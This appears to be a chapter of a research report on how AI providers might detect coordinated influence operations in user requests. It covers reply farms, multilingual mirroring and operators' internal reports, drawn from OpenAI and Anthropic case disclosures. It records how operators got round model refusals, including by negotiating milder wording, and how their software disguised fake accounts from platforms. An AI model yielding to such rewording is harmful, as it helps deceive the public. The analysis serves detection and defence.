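All of these signals can also appear in legitimate requests, because many people have good reasons to ask for one message in many versions. Advertisers test several wordings of the same offer, often within tight character limits. A teacher may want one text for readers of different ages. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses a model to rewrite test questions in the styles of many personas, to see how well other models handle different kinds of writing. Someone building a detector of fake comments might even ask for 50 colloquial complaints that seem unrelated, to use as training examples.

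As with orders for personas, the important question is whether the texts will hide who is behind them, and the provider has to look for hints of that in the rest of the conversation. One hint would be an order for exactly as many comments as there are account names in an attached list. Another may be what the user does with the batch. A copywriter tends to pick one or two versions and ask for improvements, whereas an operator with 20 accounts needs all 20 comments and another 20 the next day.

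An instruction to make the texts look spontaneous, like the one in the Kenyan case, is stronger evidence, but operators can ask for "a range of tones" instead. In Tech and Tariffs, one user supplied better evidence by describing the social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and telling ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China. Without those remarks, the requests for large numbers of short, chatty comments could have come from an ordinary company's social media manager.

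## Requests for short replies to other people's posts

An account with no followers can reach readers by commenting under a popular post. In reply farming, an operator pastes other people's posts into a model, asks for short reactions, and publishes those reactions from several accounts.

The operator of the toll campaign might begin with a newspaper's post about a bakery closing. The operator copies the post and the first few comments into a fixed instruction, such as "write four replies of under 15 words, each from a different annoyed resident, and blame the toll", then assigns the model's four replies to four accounts. The next posts might be about a late bus or low attendance at a football match.

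These requests leave several traces. If the post and its comments run to 250 words and the four replies to 50, the input is five times as long as the output. Someone who wants help with an essay usually sends a short request and gets a long answer. The instruction stays the same from one request to the next, while the post changes. All the replies bring up the toll, whether people were discussing bread, buses or football. The volume is also steady, since 20 accounts that must each post 20 times a day need 400 replies, which takes 100 requests at four replies each.

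Bad Grammar, the Russian operation on Telegram, worked in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), the operators used a model to debug code for automatic posting and to generate comments on specific Telegram posts, which they published from at least a dozen accounts. In a sample from one February, they tried to reply to three channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. One of the three posed as an American veteran's channel but came from Iran, according to Meta, so fake Russian accounts may have been replying to a fake Iranian channel.

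Replies can steer a conversation, as in the operation that OpenAI named A2Z because it so often praised Azerbaijan. One of its accounts replied to an Italian argument about leaving NATO by proposing work with Azerbaijan on energy security. The operators used models to analyse posts, draft replies and proofread them. OpenAI sampled about 150 of their accounts on X and Facebook, and the most popular one it found on X had 222 followers. When OpenAI banned the operation in June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting, and some resumed only in late August. This suggests they depended on the models, although OpenAI had also passed information to other companies.

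Some operators generate replies without pasting the original post into the model. OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) describes fake accounts on X that criticised the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the late Russian activist Alexei Navalny, under posts by its members. The comments were in English, though the posts were often in Russian. OpenAI saw no sign that the operators had used its models to read the posts, so a detector that looked for pasted posts would have missed the operation.

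### Trolling Stone

The campaign about the alleged Russian cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, which OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", included replies both to strangers and to its own material. The users probably worked from Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan, and the Pakistani part had links to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. In October 2025 the operators registered Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. They published short general news items and some of the translated articles about Rudnev on these pages.

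The comments on these articles appeared on Medium, YouTube and the Argentinian news site Perfil. Different ChatGPT accounts sometimes produced different comments on the same article. Most of the operation's comments were on its own articles. The comments praised Rudnev and denied any wrongdoing, or attacked the Argentinian legal system.

The main exception was a set of replies to *Rolling Stone Argentina*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" in June. The operators generated comments accusing the magazine of failing in its journalistic duties, and posted them under its Facebook and Instagram posts about music. Under a November post about the musician Santiago Motorizado, two Instagram accounts left comments generated with the same ChatGPT account, and one of the comments drew the reply "eh????".

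Some of the complaints cited an article that supposedly refuted the magazine's coverage, presenting it as an independent source although it came from the same operation. The article appeared under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking user in the network had edited it with ChatGPT the day before publication.

ChatGPT received the order for 20 posts a day from each fake account. A Russian-speaking user also asked it to translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan, on how many posts to make each day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. A provider that reads such instructions doesn't have to infer a quota from the timing of requests.

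The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually got fewer than ten likes, comments or shares. OpenAI thought the operators were trying to create the appearance of engagement. It still put the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because regional news outlets in Argentina had apparently published some of the articles, not because of the replies.

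The comments were public, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind them, so it is unclear whether the users pasted in the magazine's music posts or just asked for complaints about the magazine. If they just asked for complaints, the mismatch between the replies and the posts above them would be visible only on Facebook and Instagram.

### Sneer Review and High Five

Sneer Review, the Chinese operation that attacked a Taiwanese game, also replied to its own posts. OpenAI says that on TikTok and X, one account, often created for the purpose, typically made a post and others replied to it. Some accounts commented in languages that didn't match their names, including one with a Korean name that wrote in Urdu and others with Thai and Hebrew names that wrote in English.

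One TikTok video made a false accusation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. OpenAI saw the network generate 220 comments for the video, which had 199 visible comments. OpenAI concluded that most of these probably came from the model. The similar totals support this, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 199 it individually matched to generated comments.

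The operation's two TikTok videos had a total of 25,000 likes, and its main account on X typically got about 10,000 views per tweet. But a Facebook copy of one video had over 1,000 likes, 21 shares and no comments, which suggests that the likes were fake. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three, provided that the figures from X and TikTok were real.

Users in "High Five", an operation run by the Philippine marketing company Comm&Sense, first asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme in English and Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte.

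Dozens of TikTok accounts posted these comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran itself. The accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody and had at most ten followers. On Facebook, other accounts replied to reports by genuine news outlets. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to flood the comment sections. They generated several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but the report received about 23,000 in all.

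Most of the comments that OpenAI found drew no likes, replies or shares, and the rest drew only single-digit numbers. The five channels each had 6,000 to 12,000 followers, but views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI put the operation in Category Two.

Machine-written text probably doesn't explain the poor results by itself. *@GrokSet* (2026) compared replies by Grok, the chatbot that answers openly on X, with human replies in the same conversations. Grok's replies got only about 8% fewer likes. The comparison is loose because Grok is famous and users summon it, but the result fits OpenAI's view that the popularity of the posting account matters more than the use of AI.

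### Accounts that expose themselves

Software that posts whatever a model returns will also post its refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, used these refusals to find a network on Twitter (now X). They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin a refusal, and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to humans who were sharing ChatGPT's answers.

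The phrase was therefore poor evidence on its own. But some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links produced 1,140 accounts. The researchers called this network "fox8" after one of the sites. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, and 36% of its posts were replies. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts outside the network that had posted the phrase.

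Bad Grammar's comments often included similar phrases, such as "As an AI model", according to *Disinformation Documented*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A careful operator can catch these phrases before posting. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers who had models edit social media posts also received some refusals. To detect them, they asked a second model whether each text could be a social media post, which they found worked better than searching for keywords. Accounts that still publish refusals probably belong to operators who do little checking of the model's output.

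A leaked prompt can also be fake. In June 2024 an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian user whose ChatGPT credits had run out. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for Donald Trump in English. The account had often supported Trump, according to The Daily Dot. OpenAI found that the message could not have come from its models, because the code was invalid and gave the wrong name for the model. Someone, probably in the United States, had apparently written it by hand.

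The same person had earlier used OpenAI's models to pick arguments on X about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat, mainly by instructing them to be argumentative. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category Three, which means the invented prompt spread further than most real reply farms.

### Measurements since fox8

Researchers still use the fox8 accounts to test detectors. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built what amounts to a reply farm to train better detectors. They took 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then wrote replies at the same points in the discussions. The models received a description of each user and, in half the runs, samples of that user's responses to similar threads.

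The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On messages of up to 50 characters, three general-purpose detectors scored only 0.59 to 0.62. The best detector trained on the new data scored 0.92 on these messages and 0.99 on messages over 150 characters. Imitations based on samples of a user's earlier replies were harder to detect.

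Even the new detectors scored only about 0.72 on single fox8 tweets, but one reached about 0.97 when the researchers averaged its scores over 20 tweets per account. An account that met Trolling Stone's quota would post that many in a day. But Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that fox8 is old and that its bots had revealed themselves, so newer networks may be much harder to detect.

Recent estimates of machine writing on Reddit do not measure reply farming, because they also count text from honest people who used a chatbot. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that models wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares comments in information-seeking communities with those in other communities. One detector indicated that machine-written comments had fallen by 5.7% in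 the information-seeking communities relative to the others, while another showed no such fall. Estimates can also depend largely on the chosen threshold. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) counts a comment as machine-assisted if its score for human authorship is below the 30th percentile.

### Honest replies

A hotel that uses a model to answer its reviews produces many of the same traces as a reply farm. An employee pastes in a long complaint and asks for two polite sentences, repeating the same instruction for perhaps dozens of reviews a day. An influence operator may also do this work. In the Russian "Stop News" case, the users who wrote criticism of Ukraine also generated an "official reply" to a customer's review of a company in St Petersburg. OpenAI found no indication that the company was involved in the political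 work.

People who write in a second language paste in messages to understand them, then ask for help replying. According to OpenAI, the Cambodian scammers in a case called "Wrong Number" made similar requests, typically alternating between translating an incoming message into Chinese and translating their response back. Anyone with foreign friends might make the same sequence of requests. The content of the messages was more revealing, because the scammers offered high pay for trivial tasks and later demanded deposits.

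Commercial reply assistants are harder to separate from reply farms. These products typically put a button beside each post that lets the customer choose a tone and get a suggested reply. If the vendor buys access from a model provider, the provider may see one business account sending the same instruction with thousands of unrelated posts. The replies contradict one another because the customers have different opinions.

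An operator can hide among such customers. The gambling network that OpenAI called "Bet Bot" reached OpenAI's models through an Israeli startup. It picked conversations on X that already had at least two participants and made a fake persona join in. OpenAI does not say what the startup sold or whether it also had honest customers.

In *Asking Grok* (2026), researchers collected 169,137 pairs of user requests and Grok replies on 69,157 different posts. Some users asked Grok to "generate a funny comment about this". These replies are openly automated, so readers aren't deceived about who wrote them.

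### Traces that survive the comparison

The table shows what each kind of user would probably produce. It treats all customers of a reply assistant as one account, which is how a provider might see them.

| Trace | Brand account | Second-language user | Reply assistant | Reply farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long input, short output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Same instruction around changing posts | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
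| Steady daily volume | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Usually |
| Unrelated topics steered to one theme | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Several supposed speakers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opposed identities | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Replies to one's own posts as a stranger | No | No | Rarely | Often |

Steering replies towards one theme helps distinguish a sockpuppet network from a brand answering its customers, because people who write to a hotel, for example, are usually already discussing the hotel. But a small business might also use a reply assistant to mention its product wherever it can, and some network operators avoid their theme in public. Bet Bot's personas mostly talked about sport and apparently saved the gambling links for private messages. In another case, scammers replied to posts about golf to make contact with American men in medical professions.

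Replies written for several supposed speakers are stronger evidence of a persona network when they all answer the same post. This holds even if the operator never describes the speakers, since nobody has an obvious use for 200 different comments of their own under one video. If the requests come through a vendor's reply assistant, the provider can apply this test only if the vendor passes on an identifier for each customer. Otherwise, 200 honest customers reacting to the same football result will look like one operator.

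Requests to write as people with opposing views are rarer in honest use, but not every reply farm makes them. Bad Grammar's personas sometimes disagreed under the same Telegram post, and Sneer Review generated comments both for and against closing the American aid agency USAID, but High Five kept to one side. The person behind the Russian hoax argued with people on many subjects through a single X account, so requests for argumentative replies are not enough to show a network.

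Replies to one's own posts may be the most useful trace, because a provider can check for them directly. If a user pastes in text that matches something the model wrote earlier and asks for strangers' reactions to it, the user may be preparing both sides of a conversation. In Trolling Stone, the operators used separate ChatGPT accounts for many of the articles and comments, so the provider would have had to search across accounts. A blogger who asks how readers might react to a draft would produce the same match, so the provider might have to check whether those reactions were posted as comments on the published article.

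## Requests for the same message in several languages

In multilingual mirroring, an operator puts one message into several languages and gives each version a new invented speaker, who appears to live where people speak that language. By contrast, when a charity translates an appeal into Polish, the charity is still the speaker.

Suppose a client hires an operator to campaign against a lorry toll on a motorway through the Alps. The operator types one claim in English, that the toll will make food more expensive, and asks for a short Facebook comment written as if by a local in each of four countries. Translated into English, the comments might read as follows.

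| Language | Supposed speaker | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| German | Pensioner in Innsbruck | "Tomatoes cost a fortune already, and now Vienna wants a toll on every lorry that brings them." |
| Italian | Greengrocer in Verona | "My suppliers will pay the toll and my customers will pay for it in peaches. Thanks, Rome." |
| Polish | Lorry driver in Katowice | "I drive that road twice a week and Warsaw does nothing. Whatever they charge me, you'll pay at the supermarket." |
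| Dutch | Student in Venlo | "Another toll for lorries, another euro on my shopping. Does anyone in The Hague buy groceries?" |

The four versions share only the claim about the toll. The town, the job, the personal details and the government to blame all change, whereas a translator would have kept the pensioner and her tomatoes in all four.

A detector can compare the language of the prompt, the language of the output, and the place where the persona claims to live. The provider always has the prompt and the output, but it knows the place only if the user states it or the text mentions it. An English prompt for a Polish comment is unremarkable, even if the comment mentions living in Katowice, because the user may live there. It is harder to explain why a user would request comments in one afternoon that claim home towns in four countries, since one person can speak four languages but can't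 be a local in all four places.

Sometimes a translation is deceptive only because of where it is published. Anthropic describes a contractor with links to Russia who used Claude to turn material from Telegram channels into articles in Latin American Spanish. Some of the articles went to Sputnik en Español, a Russian state outlet that publishes under its own name. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin narratives as local commentary, and the requests for the two outlets could have looked identical.

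### Russian prompts and English posts

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, the supposed think-tank with the copied articles. The institute's website gave an address in Israel. The users prompted in Russian, mostly for posts in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The posts appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that looked like ordinary people's but mainly posted its articles.

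One user generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. Someone who manages channels in languages they read poorly would need such summaries, but so would a Russian speaker who follows foreign news.

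OpenAI does not report that these channels published one message in several languages. The case is therefore better evidence of a language mismatch than of mirroring.

The institute's website contained the kind of clues that the users wanted ChatGPT to hide. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles, so any reader could see this clue, but it did not appear in the company's own records.

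The social media posts typically got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

### Two operations with about 20 languages

LKM Company, the French advertising agency with the invented news sites, worked in more languages. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54002, counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 sites. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, with a slant for each national audience. The operators also moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context.

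On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone of each article for a different region. Anthropic does not say which languages these articles were in, so the timing is good evidence of coordination but not necessarily of mirroring across languages.

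The agency also rewrote individual stories to suit opposing political sides. A provider looking for one claim in many languages would therefore have to sort the versions by political side first, as with Uncle Spam's comments on tariffs.

In the case that Anthropic calls GTG-34001, three accounts belonged to people working within or for Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had Claude turn official intelligence bulletins into content in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and they planned to reach 20 languages. One user wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The users also wanted posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or independent news sources.

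Anthropic gives no figures for how much the Iranians produced in each language. It found the content on several platforms, including Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service where channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards shared it with Persian speakers. The Iranians aimed for 20 languages, while the French agency had published in about that many.

### Matching a sentence with its translation

The provider can see the whole batch if an operator requests every version in one conversation, but has to search for related texts across languages if the requests come from separate sessions or accounts. Near-duplicate searches that work within one language are little help here, because Polish and Dutch comments about the same toll, for example, share almost no words.

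Multilingual embedding models get around this by learning from translations. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, describe a model from Meta that covers more than 4,200 language varieties. In training, the model receives a sentence, its true translation and a number of unrelated sentences. One part of the training penalises it by

L = −log [ exp(τ cos(**x**, **z**)) / Σₖ exp(τ cos(**x**, **z**ₖ)) ]

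Here **x** is the embedding of the sentence and **z** is the embedding of its translation. The sum runs over all candidates, including the translation, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose τ is 10, and a Polish sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its English translation and of 0.5 and 0.4 with two other English sentences. The three exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 55. The translation's share of the total is 0.976, so the penalty is 0.02. If the translation had scored 0.6, its share would have been 0.67 and the penalty 0.41. Training changes the model to reduce the penalty, which moves sentences towards their translations and away from other sentences. A Polish sentence and a Dutch one that both lie close to the same English sentence also lie close to each other.

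*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model must find a sentence's true translation in a pool of sentences in another language. Janeiro and colleagues ran this test on their own model and several others. The table shows how often the closest English sentence was not the true translation.

| Model | 80 common languages | 201 languages | 1,560 languages (Bible) |
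|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual SONAR | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| SONAR, its predecessor | 0.2% | 1.4% | 68.7% |
| mE5-large | 0.3% | 7.5% | 72.4% |
| LaBSE | 1.1% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3% | 27.0% | 85.4% |

Every model made more errors once the test included languages with less training data. The Bible test also uses a different kind of text, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. Meta's model did far better than the others on the Bible test, but it was wrong 22.3% of the time on AfroMT, another test with 38 languages. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), which extracts translated sentences from old grammar books, warns that multilingual embeddings may work poorly for languages the model has never seen. If an operator requested the same message in German, Spanish and a language with few written texts, a provider might connect only the German and Spanish versions.

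Even in common languages, mirrored posts are harder to match than translations. When Janeiro and colleagues added deliberately misleading English sentences to the pool, the new model's error rate in the 80 common languages rose from 0.1% to 3.0%, and LaBSE's from 1.1% to 16.6%.

A competition run by Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, comes closer to the provider's problem. Teams matched real social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and they succeeded on a post if a correct claim was among their top ten results. The best success rate was 96% when post and claim were in the same language and 86% on the task that mixed languages.

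The organisers concluded that systems generally did worse in Polish and Turkish, for which they had provided no training examples. But the winning team scored as well in Polish as in Portuguese, and better than in English, where it had to search many more claims. Teams that translated everything into English did about as well as those that used multilingual embeddings, so a provider could use either method.

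These tests guarantee that the pool contains a correct answer, but a provider doesn't know whether a given comment has any counterpart, so it needs a minimum similarity below which it ignores a match. *WebFAQ* (2025) addressed the same problem when collecting pairs of questions and answers from websites that publish help pages in several languages. It used a language model to accept or reject candidate pairs, then chose a cutoff based on those verdicts.

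Suppose the average similarity is 0.92 among literal translations of the pensioner's comment, 0.78 among the four mirrored comments, and 0.74 among real complaints about the toll from unconnected people. These values are invented, but their order is plausible. A cutoff of 0.9 would find the literal translations but miss the mirrored comments. Lowering it to 0.76 would find both, but also many of the real complaints, since individual pairs vary around the average. The search works best on faithful translations, such as company help pages, which are usually innocent.

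### Honest reasons for a language mismatch

Translation is one of the most common uses of chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which draws on a public collection of conversations, found that it was the most frequent detailed category, at about 9%, so a provider that flagged every translation would have flagged that share of the conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that translation between Urdu and English was a distinctive use in Pakistan. The donors were paid online workers, so they do not represent their countries, but many of them had honest reasons to write in one language and publish in another.

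Some people also switch languages out of habit. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studies chatbot users from Aruba and Curaçao who speak four languages, including a creole. If one of them asks for a message to a cousin in Dutch and another to a customer in Spanish, the provider sees the same input and output languages as it would from an operator. Aid groups may produce a flood warning in as many languages as the Iranians used, but every copy would normally carry the group's own name.

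The three facts can be the same for an honest migrant and a sockpuppet. A Russian speaker in Dresden might ask in Russian for a German letter to the local newspaper, beginning "as a resident of Dresden". An operator in Moscow could send the same request through a VPN that makes it appear to come from Germany. VPN use is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and Claude is blocked in Iran, so honest users in those countries need a VPN too.

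Even a request to remove foreign-sounding language can be innocent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven detectors of machine-written text wrongly flagged more than half of the English exam essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer. A student who fears a false accusation therefore has good reason to send a request much like those of the Burke Institute's promoters.

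Later research complicates this finding. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to 100% of the manuscripts, depending on the detector. After professional editing, one detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the study included no native authors for comparison. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the earlier result for English.

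These error rates do not apply to a provider's search for mirrored messages, because the provider knows what its own model wrote. But they show how easily a language signal can penalise people for how they write, and how much the penalty depends on the tool and the language. A rule that treated language mismatch as suspicious would mainly flag people who work in a second language, because native speakers writing for a local audience rarely trigger it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their accounts of these cases how many innocent users showed the same mismatch.

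### Other evidence in the three cases

*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) recommends judging clusters of posts by a combination of measures, including timing, wording and meaning. It found that Rybar, the Russian network, had the most uniform content of any source for most of the events studied, but the lowest combined score among the Telegram channels. A channel that covers a narrow subject will repeat itself even without coordination. One of the measures also tended to be higher in languages where words take many forms, so comparing sources across languages can be misleading.

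The two companies report using much more than language in their investigations:

| Case | Language pattern | Other reported evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Russian prompts, mostly English posts | Instructions to hide Russian origin, matching posts on five sites, copied articles |
| LKM Company | About 20 languages | Shared hosting, web domains registered within ten weeks, invented journalists, articles published within three minutes |
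| Iranian institutions | Six languages, 20 planned | Users' statements about their jobs, official branding in documents, public information about the people, account data |

Outsiders can examine much of the evidence against LKM Company because Anthropic published a sample of the sites and the identifier of their shared hosting. In the Iranian case, the most direct evidence came from private conversations, although Anthropic says public sources confirmed some of the people's identities.

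Journalists and researchers have checked part of the Burke Institute case. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an American professor listed as an expert on the institute's website told Fortune she had no connection with the institute. Two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt) reports that the website also named at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, none of whom had heard of it.

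The institute rejects the accusation. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and credits its sources in full. It also said that other people's use of its publications does not prove it works with them. The misused names undermine its claim to be a genuine community of experts, but they do not show who was typing in Russian. OpenAI says it cannot determine how the users in Russia were related to the institute or to the few people in Israel who seem to have represented it.

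## Requests that expose the operation behind the posts

People who ask for posts seldom mention who will publish them, so a provider has to guess whether the user means to deceive readers. Operators reveal more when they ask for help running the network. Suppose the operator of the toll campaign pastes in notes and asks for a report to the client. The notes mention 20 accounts, 2,000 replies that week, and three accounts that X suspended and the operator replaced. None of this text will appear on X, but the provider can tell from it that one person controls all 20 accounts.

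Users also make operational requests for staff instructions, account-management software and client proposals. In two of the operations that OpenAI reported in 2026, users asked mainly for help with internal reports rather than with posts.

### A Chinese official's status reports

The Chinese law enforcement official who kept a kind of diary in ChatGPT called the work "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, according to OpenAI, the official asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's incoming prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included using fake email accounts, posing as foreign residents, to complain to Japanese politicians, and fake social media accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living.

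ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the official asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report listed hashtags that the operators had supposedly launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created around then too. The official had described the plan about two weeks earlier, and so could not have copied it from these posts. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for batches of political comments in ChatGPT would have missed the campaign.

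Other reports by the official described earlier work against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI looked for public traces of it, with mixed results.

| Claim by the official | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the activist Jie Lijian | Voice of America's Chinese service reported such a hoax in 2023 |
| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" published personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 |
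| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day |
| Thousands of abusive complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's real account | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm the complaints |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | None reported |

The figures for the size of the effort also come from the official. According to one report, 300 operators worked in a single province, and according to others, there were similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI based its estimate of "at least hundreds" of staff on these reports. The official also described thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms, over 100 tactics and the use of locally run models.

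In one update, the official counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The official also admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. These admissions are more believable than the successes the official reported, because an official has little reason to invent failures.

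### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian think-tank in Latin America that called itself the Social Research Center. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the centre's invented head. According to the American broadcaster NPR, the users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this had helped get them caught.

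The internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals, which led OpenAI to conclude that the users probably controlled the centre and were not just working for it or monitoring it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*. The centre's articles would have revealed little about who ran it. Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that OpenAI found more than 60 of them, many containing original research. Local employees had apparently written them in good faith.

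The reports also described a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had set up a fake email address for Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

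In Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company supposedly warned that the government would declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. OpenAI put the operation in Category Five because there was evidence that it had drawn public comment from politicians in several countries.

Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* reports that OpenAI matched some of the operators' claims with media reports, fact-checks and official denials, but could not confirm them all. A news story about a school event shows that the event happened, but not who suggested it. The emails the schools received would be better evidence of who did.

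The distinction matters because, as CNA reports, these operators also looked for incidents to take credit for. An operator who claims to have caused a real incident from the news can always cite a news story as support. In the Takaichi case, the plan came before the public activity, so the operator could not have picked that activity from the news and then claimed credit for it. A provider that keeps dated requests can compare them with the dates of public activity in other cases too.

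### Software for a thousand accounts

In a case Anthropic calls GTG-84005, a user built a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, particularly on race, religion and royalty. The user also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for running about a thousand fake accounts on X.

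Before using these accounts in a campaign, the software "warmed up" the accounts by making them look for a while as if they belonged to real people. It regularly renewed their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser, and their IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. Otherwise, X might notice that a thousand supposedly unrelated accounts shared a browser or a connection.

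Another setting controlled the number of artificial views for each target. Anthropic saw a request to support Malaysia's prime minister with a million views on his account. The request does not show that he knew about it.

Some of these features have honest uses. An agency may want one dashboard for many clients' accounts, and a company that tests websites may need to change cookies and IP addresses. Artificial views are harder to explain. The user can give the setting a harmless name, but still has to describe what it should do to get working software. Someone who wants comments about a toll, by contrast, can get usable ones without mentioning the 20 accounts.

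Claude refused some of the requests, in one case after identifying a document as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

### A doctrine file and rules for staff

In another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-84002, a user gave Claude a "master doctrine file" in hundreds of sessions, with the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file helped set up an AI persona called "Deadshot" on the user's private platform. It listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence.

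Such a file saves the user from explaining the task each time. It also lets the provider see the purpose of the whole operation even when the request is routine, such as correcting the headings in a briefing.

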